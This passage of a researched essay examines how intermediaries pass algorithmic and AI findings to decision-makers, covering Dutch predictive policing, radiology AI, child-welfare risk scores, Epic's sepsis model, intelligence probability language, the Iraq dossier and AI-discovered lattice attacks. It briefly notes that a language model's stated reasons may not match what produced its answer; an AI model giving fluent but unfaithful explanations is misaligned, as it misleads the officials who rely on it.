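The managers followed what they took to be an algorithm's advice without questioning it, but the advice came from the intelligence officers who acted as intermediaries. This was not automation bias, because the officers were the ones using the system, and they overruled it freely. Real authority over deployment had moved to the back office, while the managers thought they had delegated some of it to a machine.

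The managers needed to know, for each recommendation, what CAS had predicted and what the intelligence officer had changed. The usual remedies for automation bias would not have helped. An audit of CAS would have tested predictions that no longer reached the managers. A course on the weaknesses of algorithms might have made them more sceptical of CAS without reducing their trust in the slide.

The algorithm's reputation also protected the intelligence officers from challenge. Waardenburg and colleagues describe a briefing at which patrol officers objected to one of the suspects presented, because they knew him as too tough a criminal for the nuisance case he was supposed to explain. An intelligence officer had found him in the police databases and added him by hand. The commander ended the discussion by saying that the information came from the intelligence department, so there was surely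 a reasonable link. Another officer said that a neighbourhood officer might be subjective and have an agenda, whereas the data might point to something else. But the data he preferred to a neighbourhood officer's local knowledge partly reflected the judgement of intelligence officers working in an office.

When preparing the slides for patrols, two intelligence officers once had to choose between two locations that CAS often flagged and two new ones. They chose the new ones because they thought patrol officers would get bored with the same places. Keeping patrols interested is a sensible aim, but the patrols had no way of knowing that it had influenced the choice.

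Nobody compared the accuracy of the intelligence officers' recommendations with that of CAS, so the managers may have been better or worse off. The officers had information that the model lacked, and their complaint about burglary times sounds reasonable. But the managers lost the chance to notice if the officers' recommendations were worse.

### If the system could explain itself

CAS was a simple model, and this affects how much the study says about newer systems. A logistic regression adds up the contributions of its predictors:

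log-odds of a crime = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*₄₇*x*₄₇

Each *x* is the value of a predictor in a given square, and each *b* is the weight the model has learned for it. One intelligence officer told Waardenburg that even a top three of reasons would be better than nothing. For this kind of model, a short program can compare each term with its average across all squares and list the largest differences. From that list, Fred could have seen roughly whether past crimes or signs of wealth had turned a square red. The list would not reveal the causes of crime, and it can mislead when predictors overlap.

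Waardenburg calls the boundary between the intelligence officers and the model impassable, and says that the size of the data and the number of predictions made CAS opaque in practice even to its makers. Judging by the formula, the obstacle seems to have been at least as much organisational as technical. She acknowledges that the force was hierarchical and divided into silos, and that other organisations might have brought the two groups together. She expects greater consequences with more advanced and opaque models.

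A language model would have answered the question about the red square immediately. The intelligence officers might then have kept using the system, because they could have given the managers a reason. But a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, so the officers might also have passed on a fluent but wrong explanation. In Anthropic's trial, a board would have thought it was hearing the analyst when much of the reasoning came from the AI. The Dutch managers made the opposite mistake and attributed the officers' judgment to the system. Officials could make either mistake when they cannot see what the AI and the intermediary each contributed.

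Different software would probably not make the managers more patient. They checked their phones while the intelligence officers explained their slides, and they asked for as little as possible. The pattern extended beyond this station. At the 14 regional and national gatherings Waardenburg attended, intelligence officers at first shared their difficulties in interpreting the predictions and later stressed the need to replace them. All of them worked for the same police force, however, and a profession that expects to see evidence might treat its intermediaries differently.

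### Radiologists who questioned the AI

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital. Over ten months, the researchers recorded more than 1,000 diagnoses, made with and without AI. Each department had an AI tool that gave results without reasons. The radiologists formed their own view before opening the tool's result, which differed from theirs in most cases.

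| Diagnosis | What the AI showed | What the radiologists usually did |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | Circles around suspected nodules on a CT scan | Examined each circle and often changed their findings |
| Breast cancer | Shapes marking suspicious areas on a mammogram | Glanced at the marks and dismissed them |
| Bone age | An age in years and months, from a hand X-ray | Looked at the same X-ray again and kept their answer |

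The lung radiologists could investigate a circle even though the tool did not explain it. They scrolled through neighbouring slices of the scan, adjusted the contrast and compared earlier scans. A small white spot that continues from slice to slice is probably a blood vessel, while one that ends abruptly may be a nodule. One radiologist, puzzled by three unexpected marks, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Lebovitz and colleagues call such checks "AI interrogation practices".

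The radiologists in the bone-age department had little evidence with which to question the tool's results. They compared a single X-ray with textbook pictures at one-year intervals, while the tool returned answers such as 11 years and 8 months. They could not tell which bones it had used. Software to highlight the influential parts of the X-ray existed for that algorithm, but the hospital had not installed it. The breast radiologists had more evidence, but they handled over 100 patients a day and had under three minutes for each. Their tool had also marked harmless tissue for years, which had convinced them that it was not worth the effort.

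Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that experts are more likely to question an AI's results when it detects things they might miss, when they have time, and when they have rich evidence of their own. Three departments are too few to separate these explanations. The last one fits the Dutch case well, because a radiologist can check whether a nodule is in the scan, while an intelligence officer who doubted a prediction could look only at past events.

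The researchers did not know what later happened to the patients, so they could not show that the lung radiologists' extra work made their reports more accurate. Lebovitz and colleagues argue that review without real engagement is close to automation. That is true of people who accept every result, but the breast and bone-age radiologists mostly ignored the tool, which is closer to working without it. A hospital director who heard that all three departments "used AI with human review" would have been poorly informed about each.

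The problem seems to have lasted into 2025. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, from the Radiological Society of North America, reports on an editorial published that year by the physician Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar. Rajpurkar says radiology is "stuck between distrust and dependence", and he and Topol propose giving AI and radiologists separate tasks instead of having one assist the other.

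### Call screeners and a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator when someone reports possible child abuse or neglect. From August 2016, a tool gave the screener a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records. The tool marked the most serious cases for mandatory investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close one. For a time, a software fault made the tool wrongly read some records as zero, so some families received the wrong score. This created a test that researchers could not ethically run on purpose. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the screeners did.

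The screeners used the tool but did not always follow it. Among the cases that the correctly calculated model would have marked as mandatory, the share they sent for investigation rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they sent for investigation almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Their choices seem to have been good, since investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

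The screeners were less successful with false alarms. Of all the cases the tool marked as mandatory, they sent 66% for investigation, compared with 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They were somewhat more sceptical of the mistaken warnings but still acted on most of them. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, since the recalculated score is only the model's estimate and can be wrong about the child.

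In the mandatory cases, the screener also had to convince a supervisor before closing one. Supervisors must have agreed in about a third of these cases, and in 43% of those marked mandatory by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not observe these conversations, so they do not know how often supervisors refused or what persuaded those who agreed. Still, the figures suggest that screeners can exercise their own judgment even when a rule requires them to get approval.

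De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the screeners heard the call and could open the original records, which still contained the right information. The screeners had also learned to do the job before the tool existed, and that advantage will disappear as new staff replace them.

Correcting individual cases also did not reveal the fault. The screen showed a score but none of the inputs, so a screener who disagreed with the score had no reason to suspect a software error and may have just given more weight to the call. The officials in charge of the service needed to know that the tool was broken, but they would not have learned this from dozens of sensible decisions that screeners made separately. They might have learned it from a regular count of how often screeners overruled the tool, and in what kind of case.

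### Relying on the supplier's figures

The county recalculated its scores and let outside researchers examine the fault. An organisation that buys a commercial system may have little information beyond what the supplier provides. A hospital director deciding whether to switch on a warning system will probably ask the hospital's own software specialists. If they have only the supplier's figures, the director gets the supplier's opinion from a colleague, which is a mild form of capture even if the supplier has done no one any favours.

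Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records at many American hospitals, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 a team led by Andrew Wong tested it independently. According to the summary in *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were right. The model's AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Its AUC in this test was 0.63, worse than earlier reports had suggested. Other outside tests found values from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

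One likely reason for the poor results is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so some of the model's warnings only repeated their suspicions.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. The company reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, cite a video meeting with two Epic employees for those figures. They tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, setting the alert level in each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

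| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score that triggered an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The company's claim held up this time, and the new version beat the old one at every site. But hospitals could learn little from the AUC about what the alerts would be like to work with. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, yet four out of five visits flagged there did not involve sepsis, because sepsis was so rare. To find one patient who would develop sepsis within four hours, staff would have had to check between 24 and 69 high scores. A score of 30 would have set off an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not at the other two sites, so a specialist could not safely use another hospital's alert level.

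On Epic's recommendation, the study also excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. In Michigan these were 30% of sepsis cases. If the model caught 60% of the other cases, it caught about 42% of all cases. The exclusion is defensible, since a forecast is little use to a patient who is already ill, but a director who heard only "60%" would not know these patients had been left out.

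This shows how weak a check can be when the supplier provides the evidence, though not that anyone at a hospital hid bad results to please Epic. Wong and colleagues say that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients. In August 2025, four years after the critical study, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, compared with 95 that used the second. Some may have had good local results or found it expensive to switch, and a director at any of them could reasonably ask which reason applied.

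Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model locally, and their study shows a way to do it. After the four health systems switched to the new version, they kept the old one running in the background, producing scores that no doctor saw. A hospital could run a new system the same way before relying on it. The specialist could then give the director a count of cases caught and false alarms, which is much harder for a supplier to dispute than a specialist's doubts. Emory's six hospitals recorded 1,880 visits with sepsis in two months, enough for a fairly precise answer. A small hospital might need years to record as many, but it could combine its results with those of other hospitals, as the four health systems did without sharing patient data.

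## Intelligence analysts who report AI-derived findings to officials

Intelligence analysts can seldom test a new warning system the way a hospital can, by running it in the background for two months and counting what it catches. Foreign campaigns to disrupt elections are rare, and some are never discovered. A minister who hears that an AI system has found one therefore depends on the judgement of the people who report it.

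In Britain, the intelligence agencies collect secret material and pass it to all-source analysts elsewhere in government. The Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO) writes assessments for the Prime Minister, the National Security Council and senior policymakers. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), made up of senior people from across government and chaired by the head of the JIO, reviews and endorses these assessments.

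The JIO compares analysis to fitting together the pieces of a jigsaw, and assessment to understanding the picture even when some pieces are missing. In the election example, analysis might show that several thousand accounts are coordinating their posts. Assessment would cover who probably runs them, what they want and what the government should expect next. A classifier helps mainly with the analysis. Committee members probably see a draft of the assessment but not the classifier's error rates, so they can more easily check the argument than the AI's output.

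### What senior officials wanted before they would act

The JIO and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study by Hughes and colleagues to find out what such readers need to know about AI. The research ran from June 2023 to January 2024 and ended with the exercise in which senior officials discussed the invented election classifier.

The officials questioned the classifier much more closely than they normally question other sources. They were more willing to believe that AI could detect an event than that it could explain what caused it. They would have used its findings to open an investigation or decide what to collect next, but not as the only grounds for high-stakes action. Before acting, they wanted support from sources a person could interpret, such as secret reporting or open sources.

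Trusting AI more on events than on causes seems sensible, given how easily Okumura's language models stopped hedging their claims about causes. Requiring corroboration is also sensible, but it could exclude the findings that make the system worth having, because a pattern too faint for anyone else to see may have no other source to support it. Corroboration also protects the minister only if the other source is independent. An agent who reports a foreign campaign after reading about it in a newspaper adds no support if the newspaper got the story from someone who had seen the classifier's output.

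Hughes and colleagues recommend a layered briefing, with a main text that readers without technical knowledge can understand and an annex on the system's performance and limitations for anyone who asks. An expert could also give officials a short, optional briefing before a high-stakes meeting. One document may not suit everybody. In the exercise, a minority of officials asked how the developers had trained and tested the models, and those with technical knowledge led the discussion and left others out of parts of it. One participant admitted knowing too little about AI to feel able to decide.

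An optional annex will mostly reach people who already know what to ask. An official who feels unable to decide is probably the least likely to request it, so any caveat that could change the decision belongs in the main text.

Participants in the wider study generally thought that most finished assessments need to say little more than that AI was used, because the analyst has already accounted for its limitations. Hughes and colleagues add that minor uses need no label. They also heard a concern that details about a tool could lead readers to give it too much weight. But officials in the exercise were unusually careful because they knew the evidence came from AI. Without a label, they might have questioned it no more than any other source.

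The exercise had no correct answer, so the researchers could see what assurance officials asked for but not whether it would have led to better decisions. The participants were senior officials from government departments and agencies who had gathered specifically to discuss AI, whereas a minister with ten other papers to read that evening might accept the same finding after a glance. Hughes and colleagues also expect officials to want less assurance as AI becomes familiar, which could happen whether or not the systems are reliable enough to justify it.

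### Words for uncertainty

The analyst's doubts usually reach the minister as a word or short phrase, which people can interpret very differently. In 1951, an American estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, what the phrase meant. Kent said the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had thought them much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

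In a 1964 essay, "Words of Estimative Probability", Kent proposed fixing the meanings of such words. "Almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take about six points, and "probable" would mean 75%, give or take about 12. Many of his colleagues disliked the idea, but intelligence agencies now use similar scales. The US analytic standards, known as ICD 203, define "likely" as 55% to 80%. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a post and team within the JIO, maintains the British equivalent, the Probability Yardstick.

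Publishing a scale does not ensure that people read its words as intended. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, asked 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets how likely it was that various people belonged to an insurgent group. A chart linked each person to the group with a phrase, mostly from the British scale. The table compares the median answers with the British and NATO meanings.

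| Phrase | UK meaning | NATO meaning | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to 5% | – | 30% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | under 10% | 10% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | 10–40% | 30% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | – | 60% |
| Likely | 55–75% | 60–90% | 70% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | over 90% | 85% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | – | 95% |

Most medians were close to the British meaning, but those for "remote chance" and "realistic possibility" were far from it. Individual answers for "remote chance" ranged from 5% to 65%. The participants were not native English speakers, and the researchers did not show them the scale, so British officials might do better. But British assessments also go to allies. A NATO reader who follows NATO's definitions will take a British "highly likely" to mean more than 90%, which is higher than British analysts should mean by it.

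Dhami and colleagues also tried showing probability by the darkness or thickness of a line. Neither was clearly better than words. When the same item appeared twice, participants gave the same answer 84% of the time for words, 63% for darkness and 54% for thickness.

Numbers seem to convey the intended probabilities better than words alone. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested ways of presenting the American terms on 924 people. Readers came closest to the intended meanings when the numbers appeared in brackets beside the words. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) describes a later experiment in which 1,202 people read a forecast about displaced civilians. Readers who saw NATO's numerical range, with or without the word, agreed with NATO's meanings significantly more often than those who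 saw only the word.

In the words-only group, the median answer was about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". Many people probably chose 50% because they didn't know. The forecast also said that half of the civilians would survive or die, and some readers may have confused that half with the probability. Without the people who answered 50%, the medians fell within NATO's ranges. The participants were members of the public, but the result is still a warning about readers who don't clearly understand the scale.

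Defenders of verbal probabilities reply that a number can make a guess look like a measurement and that some readers are uncomfortable with percentages. But *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that verbal probabilities convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey the probability, while numbers do the opposite. "There is a realistic possibility of interference" sounds like a reason to act, and "interference is unlikely" like a reason not to, although the two may be only a few percentage points apart. An analyst who is supposed to leave policy to the minister may therefore influence it by choosing one phrase over the other.

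### From an AI's probability to a decision

Suppose that a false accusation does harm *S*, silence about a real campaign does harm *M*, and the campaign is real with probability *p*. The minister should accuse the foreign state if

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *S*, or equivalently *p* > *S*/(*S* + *M*)

A minister who thinks a false accusation ten times as bad as silence should accuse only if the probability is above 10/11, or about 91%. If the classifier and the other sources together point to 92%, the minister should accuse. But the British scale has no phrase for 92%, because its designers deliberately left gaps, including one between "highly likely", which stops at 90%, and "almost certain", which starts at 95%. A minister who reads the phrases correctly will stay silent if the analyst rounds down to "highly likely" and accuse if the analyst rounds up to "almost certain". The analyst therefore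 has real authority over the decision, perhaps without knowing the minister's threshold.

An official's misreading of a probability phrase can matter more than the analyst's rounding. Suppose an AI system puts the chance of an attack on the electoral register at 3%, and a precaution that would prevent it costs a tenth as much as the attack would. The precaution is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is above 10%, so the minister should decline it. But if the analyst writes "a remote chance", a minister who reads the phrase as the median Dutch participant did will think the risk is 30% and pay for the precaution.

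Probability phrases are also hard to combine. An analyst might write that the accounts are highly likely to be acting in concert and that, if they are, a foreign state is likely to be directing them. On the British scale, the probability that both are true is between 44% (0.80 × 0.55) and about 68% (0.90 × 0.75). A minister who remembers only "highly likely" will greatly overestimate that probability. Dhami and colleagues cite research in which analysts combined such phrases largely by guesswork.

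The AI's figure may also be wrong. A classifier is well calibrated if 92% of the accounts it rates at 92% turn out to be part of a campaign. One that was well calibrated on last year's data may not be now, because campaigns change their methods. Hughes and colleagues cite a study in which 91% of machine-learning models got worse as new data diverged from their training data. The analyst should therefore treat the classifier's number as one piece of evidence and give the minister a separate judgement, preferably with a numerical range.

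British analysts also rate their analytical confidence, which describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement, not how likely the event is. An analyst could be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst using an AI classifier might report a 90% probability with low confidence because nobody has tested the classifier on the language of the country concerned. A minister who hears only "90%" or only "low confidence" will misunderstand the finding. ICD 203 tells American analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

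### The caveats that disappeared before the Iraq war

In March 2002 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee described intelligence on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as "sporadic and patchy". In September the government published a dossier based on the committee's assessments, and Prime Minister Tony Blair told Parliament that the intelligence was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no stockpiles of such weapons.

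Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, led a review of the intelligence that reported in July 2004. His committee concluded that the dossier had not made the limits of the intelligence clear enough, and that publishing it with the JIC's authority had led people to put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear. The dossier's judgements went to the outer limits of the evidence but not beyond them. One well-known claim was that Iraq could deploy chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes. This probably referred to short-range battlefield munitions, but the dossier did not say so, and the committee thought the claim should not have appeared without that explanation.

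Some caveats had disappeared earlier. According to Hughes and colleagues' summary of the review, several of the JIC's own key judgements did not properly reflect how weak the intelligence behind them was. Specialists in the Defence Intelligence Staff thought parts of the dossier were too strong, but their superiors believed that a new report, which the specialists had not seen, resolved the doubts. The Secret Intelligence Service withdrew that report in 2003 because it no longer trusted the source.

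The specialists could have checked the report, but others kept it from them because it was so secret. An analyst would be in much the same position if a manager said that a more powerful system, which the analyst was not allowed to examine, had settled the question. This could happen with a classified or proprietary AI system.

The United States had a similar failure. A Senate committee found in 2004 that the public version of the main American estimate left out qualifying phrases such as "we judge", so opinions read like facts. In both countries, caveats were most easily lost when officials turned an assessment into a public argument. A layered briefing would not have prevented this, because officials already had access to the more cautious versions.

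### Whether officials pressed the analysts

Butler's committee found no evidence of deliberate distortion, or that policy concerns had pulled the JIC's assessments in a particular direction, but it said that helping to make the government's case had strained the JIC's neutrality. The Senate committee likewise found no evidence that officials had pressed American analysts to change their judgements.

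Critics of these findings argue that analysts can feel pressure without being given an order. Paul Pillar, the senior American intelligence officer for the Middle East at the time, wrote in 2006 that analysts knew the administration would welcome some conclusions and dislike others, and that this could influence them without their realising it.

Joshua Rovner developed this into a general theory in *Fixing the Facts* (2011). He argues that leaders politicise intelligence when they have publicly committed themselves to a policy and face serious opposition at home. They then need the agencies' public support, because secret intelligence carries an authority that politicians lack. He argues that this pressure helped turn uncertain assessments of Iraq into firm ones and discouraged the agencies from reconsidering them when United Nations inspectors returned and found little.

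Robert Jervis had argued against the politicisation account a year earlier, in *Why Intelligence Fails*. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. American officials pushed hardest for evidence of close ties between Iraq and al-Qaeda, yet the CIA largely resisted. If pressure had determined the analysts' conclusions, the CIA should have given way on that question first. Jervis thought that the analysts had reached a plausible conclusion from Iraq's past behaviour but held it with too much confidence.

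The two accounts partly explain different things. Analysts abroad made the same error, which is good evidence that analysts could have suspected Iraq without any pressure. It is weaker evidence about why they sounded so certain, or why they did not reconsider in early 2003. Asking the analysts may not settle whether pressure influenced them. Few analysts in Anthropic's trial mentioned the AI when explaining their choices, and people may be no better at noticing a minister's influence.

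Butler's committee wanted the JIC's chair to be someone demonstrably beyond influence, and so probably in their last job. This fits the models of collusion described earlier, since a minister has less to offer someone who wants no further promotion. The government also created PHIA in response to the review, according to PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*. The Common Analytical Standards (PHIA, 2025) tell analysts to resist any pressure, even unintended, to shape their work towards a desired assessment. Analysts should also keep a fully referenced version of each assessment, so that an inquiry can later compare its claims with the evidence.

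The dispute over political influence has returned in the United States. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered it to retract or substantially revise 19 intelligence products from the previous decade. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified them after reviewing hundreds, and the agency said they were not independent of political considerations. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) makes the opposite charge, that analysts are learning to stay silent because of firings and the withdrawal of security clearances. On either account, an analyst could reasonably conclude that an unwelcome judgement may end a career.

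AI could make it easier to give officials the conclusions they want. An analyst under pressure can ask a language model for the best case for a conclusion and have a polished draft in minutes, without persuading a sceptical colleague to write it. Software could also help protect caveats, since it can easily compare successive drafts and list the qualifications that have disappeared. Such a list would have been useful in September 2002, but only if someone outside the chain of command had received it.

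### AI in the agencies since 2024

In October 2024, Ewbank (2024) described OSIRIS, a CIA system with a chatbot that summarises open-source material, and stressed that it did not generate analytic products. By April 2026 the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Defense One's article on a speech by the deputy director, Michael Ellis. The agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before.

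Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says that nobody was involved in writing the report, while Defense One says only that AI generated it. Neither explains whether an analyst checked it before anyone used it. If one did, that analyst was still an intermediary, but one who edited the report instead of writing it.

Ellis said that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards, but would not think for them. Semafor reports that the agency expects to build the coworkers into all its analytic platforms within two years. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

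Key judgements are the short statements at the front of an assessment, which PHIA recommends so that readers can quickly find what matters most. Drafting them is an influential task because a busy official may read nothing else. Experts often followed the agent in Anthropic's trial, so an analyst who starts from an AI's draft may well edit the wording but keep the conclusions. It would be safer for the analyst to write the key judgements first and then have the system look for weaknesses.

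The CIA's leaders seem to worry more about moving too slowly. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes Ratcliffe as saying that no approach is free of risk and that the agency has to move fast. Hughes and colleagues also see a danger in delay, because analysts who do not use AI may miss patterns in material they have no time to read. An agency can accept that argument for using AI to search and translate without accepting it for using AI to make judgements.

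Ellis also said that no single company's "whims" should constrain the agency's use of AI and that the agency was looking to use several suppliers. He spoke after Anthropic had refused to relax its restrictions on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the president had ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's tools. Ellis's stated reason was freedom of operation, but using several suppliers could also limit capture by any one of them.

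Britain has disclosed less, though according to Semafor MI6 was already using AI in 2024. It is also unclear how much of the advice from Hughes and colleagues the government has adopted. They recommended standard wording for the limitations of AI and guidance on when to tell officials about its use. PHIA's 2025 standards do not mention AI, though more detailed guidance may exist inside government. The standards say that analysts should record the methods they use, but mentioning those methods in the assessment is optional. A minister might therefore act on a judgement without knowing that it came from a classifier, even though an auditor could find out. The Dutch police managers similarly did not know where their recommendations came from.

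ODNI, which oversees American intelligence agencies, issued them a common directive on AI, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025), but training may be lagging behind. The essay *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (June 2026) still calls basic AI training for all-source analysts a pressing need. It argues that they must understand the outputs of AI tools but do not need to know how to build the tools. In the study by Ma and colleagues, people who trusted AI more did no better work, so confidence alone would be a poor goal for such training.

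### Tests with intelligence analysts

Published experiments offer little evidence about how working intelligence analysts rely on AI. Horowitz and Kahn tested members of the public on a national-security task, and the analysts in Anthropic's experiment worked on farming data. Agencies may have run their own tests, but officials who receive AI-derived assessments could not learn much from any that remain secret.

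A study designed at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, would fill part of the gap. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) proposes interviewing analysts about how they deal with uncertainty and then asking them to assess AI outputs that indicate how uncertain the model is. The researchers had not yet held the interviews when they published the design in July 2025. Interviews could show which ways of displaying uncertainty analysts understand and prefer, but testing which ones help them reject bad advice would require an experiment in which the researchers know where the AI is wrong.

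Hughes and colleagues recommend formal accreditation of AI systems. In one study they reviewed, however, certificates increased novices' trust in AI but could reduce that of experts, who sometimes saw them as marketing. If this holds in government, accreditation would reassure ministers more than analysts. A certificate that listed the tasks and languages on which a system had failed might be more useful to both.

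Dreslin and Baweja begin with a case from 1988, when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Officers told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, as an attacker might. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's combat system had correctly recorded that it was climbing. A clearer display might have helped the officers, but the captain was relying mainly on what they told him.

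## Expert review of AI results in mathematics and cryptography in 2026

In 2026, AI systems found many mathematical results that human experts had missed, often with proofs that a computer could check. Nobody can prove in this way that a foreign state is behind a set of social media accounts. Even in mathematics, people still had to explain the results and advise others on what to do about them.

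An expert who receives an AI result in mathematics or cryptography has to ask whether it is true, why it is true, and what anyone should do about it. A machine-checkable certificate shows that the result is true, provided that the formal statement means what people think it means, but people still have to work out the other two questions.

### A new attack on lattice cryptography

A large quantum computer could break much of the cryptography that protects the internet. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore issued standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should resist such computers. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, depend on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Some lattice problems, such as finding the point nearest to a given location, seem to be very hard even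 for a quantum computer. The standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes them more efficient, but an attacker might be able to exploit that structure.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results that one of its unreleased models had found. Lean, a program that checks proofs written in its own formal language, had verified the proofs. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm for certain structured-lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, gives the approximate cost of the attack, which amounts to

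log₂(cost) ≈ *p*(*k*) × (log₂ *n*)²

Here *n* is the size of each structured block in the lattice, *k* is the number of blocks, and *p*(*k*) is a polynomial in *k*. To see the effect of *n* alone, suppose that *p*(*k*) is 1. The attack then takes 2⁶⁴ steps when *n* is 256, and doubling *n* raises this only to 2⁸¹. If the number of steps grew exponentially with *n*, doubling *n* might raise it from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². Larger blocks therefore add much less security than cryptographers had believed.

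But ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by adding blocks, while *n* stays at 256, and the computation the attack needs rises steeply with the number of blocks. CIRG estimated that breaking even the smallest versions of the two standards this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations (2¹⁰⁰⁰ has 302 digits). The best earlier attacks need vastly less computation and are already far beyond practical reach.

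Experts could not work out the effect on encryption from a summary. Before the paper appeared, a cryptocurrency executive posted a scrambled version of its title, and someone else used AI models to guess the original. In *Now It Can Be Told*, the quantum computing theorist Aaronson (2026) concluded from the title and what he had heard that, if the result was correct, two families of structured-lattice problems no longer counted as hard for quantum computers. He was right about the main result. After reading the paper, he added that the computation required also grows exponentially with a polynomial in the number of blocks (Tsai, 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*). This detail mattered most to people using the standards, because the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that part of the algorithm.

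### The review panel

CIRG formed while rumours of AI breakthroughs in code-breaking were spreading online. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported its launch on 29 November, when no public evidence had confirmed a practical attack. The group published its assessment the next day.

CIRG lists 21 members, including Dan Boneh of Stanford, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins and Nadia Heninger of UC San Diego. Most work at universities, and a few work in industry. Anthropic had shared the results with several members on 16 November, which gave them two weeks to review them. The others may have had less time. The members could verify some of what they reported but had to rely on their own judgment or Anthropic's word for the rest.

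| Claim in the assessment | Basis |
|---|---|
| The algorithm has the stated running time | A proof that Lean had checked and experts could read |
| Attacking the standards would cost far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations | The panel's own estimate, with help from AI models |
| Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices | Anthropic's word |
| The attack will probably improve soon | The panel's judgement |

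The last claim is a forecast of what people and AI systems will discover, so nobody can certify it. It seems reasonable, since the attack is new and few people have tried to improve it. CIRG also mentions other recent attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer and use a result from OpenAI. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had reported an attack on HAWK, another post-quantum signature scheme. But CIRG gives no probability or date for an improvement that would threaten the standards, and an official would need at least a rough estimate to decide how much to spend on alternatives.

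Anthropic's third reported claim was that it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. How reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly it searched. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of having a serious weakness. If a thorough search that would find the weakness 80% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%, but if a cursory search that would find it only 10% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 9%. CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they failed to break, and how much effort they spent on each. Without that information, the panel could only relay Anthropic's claim.

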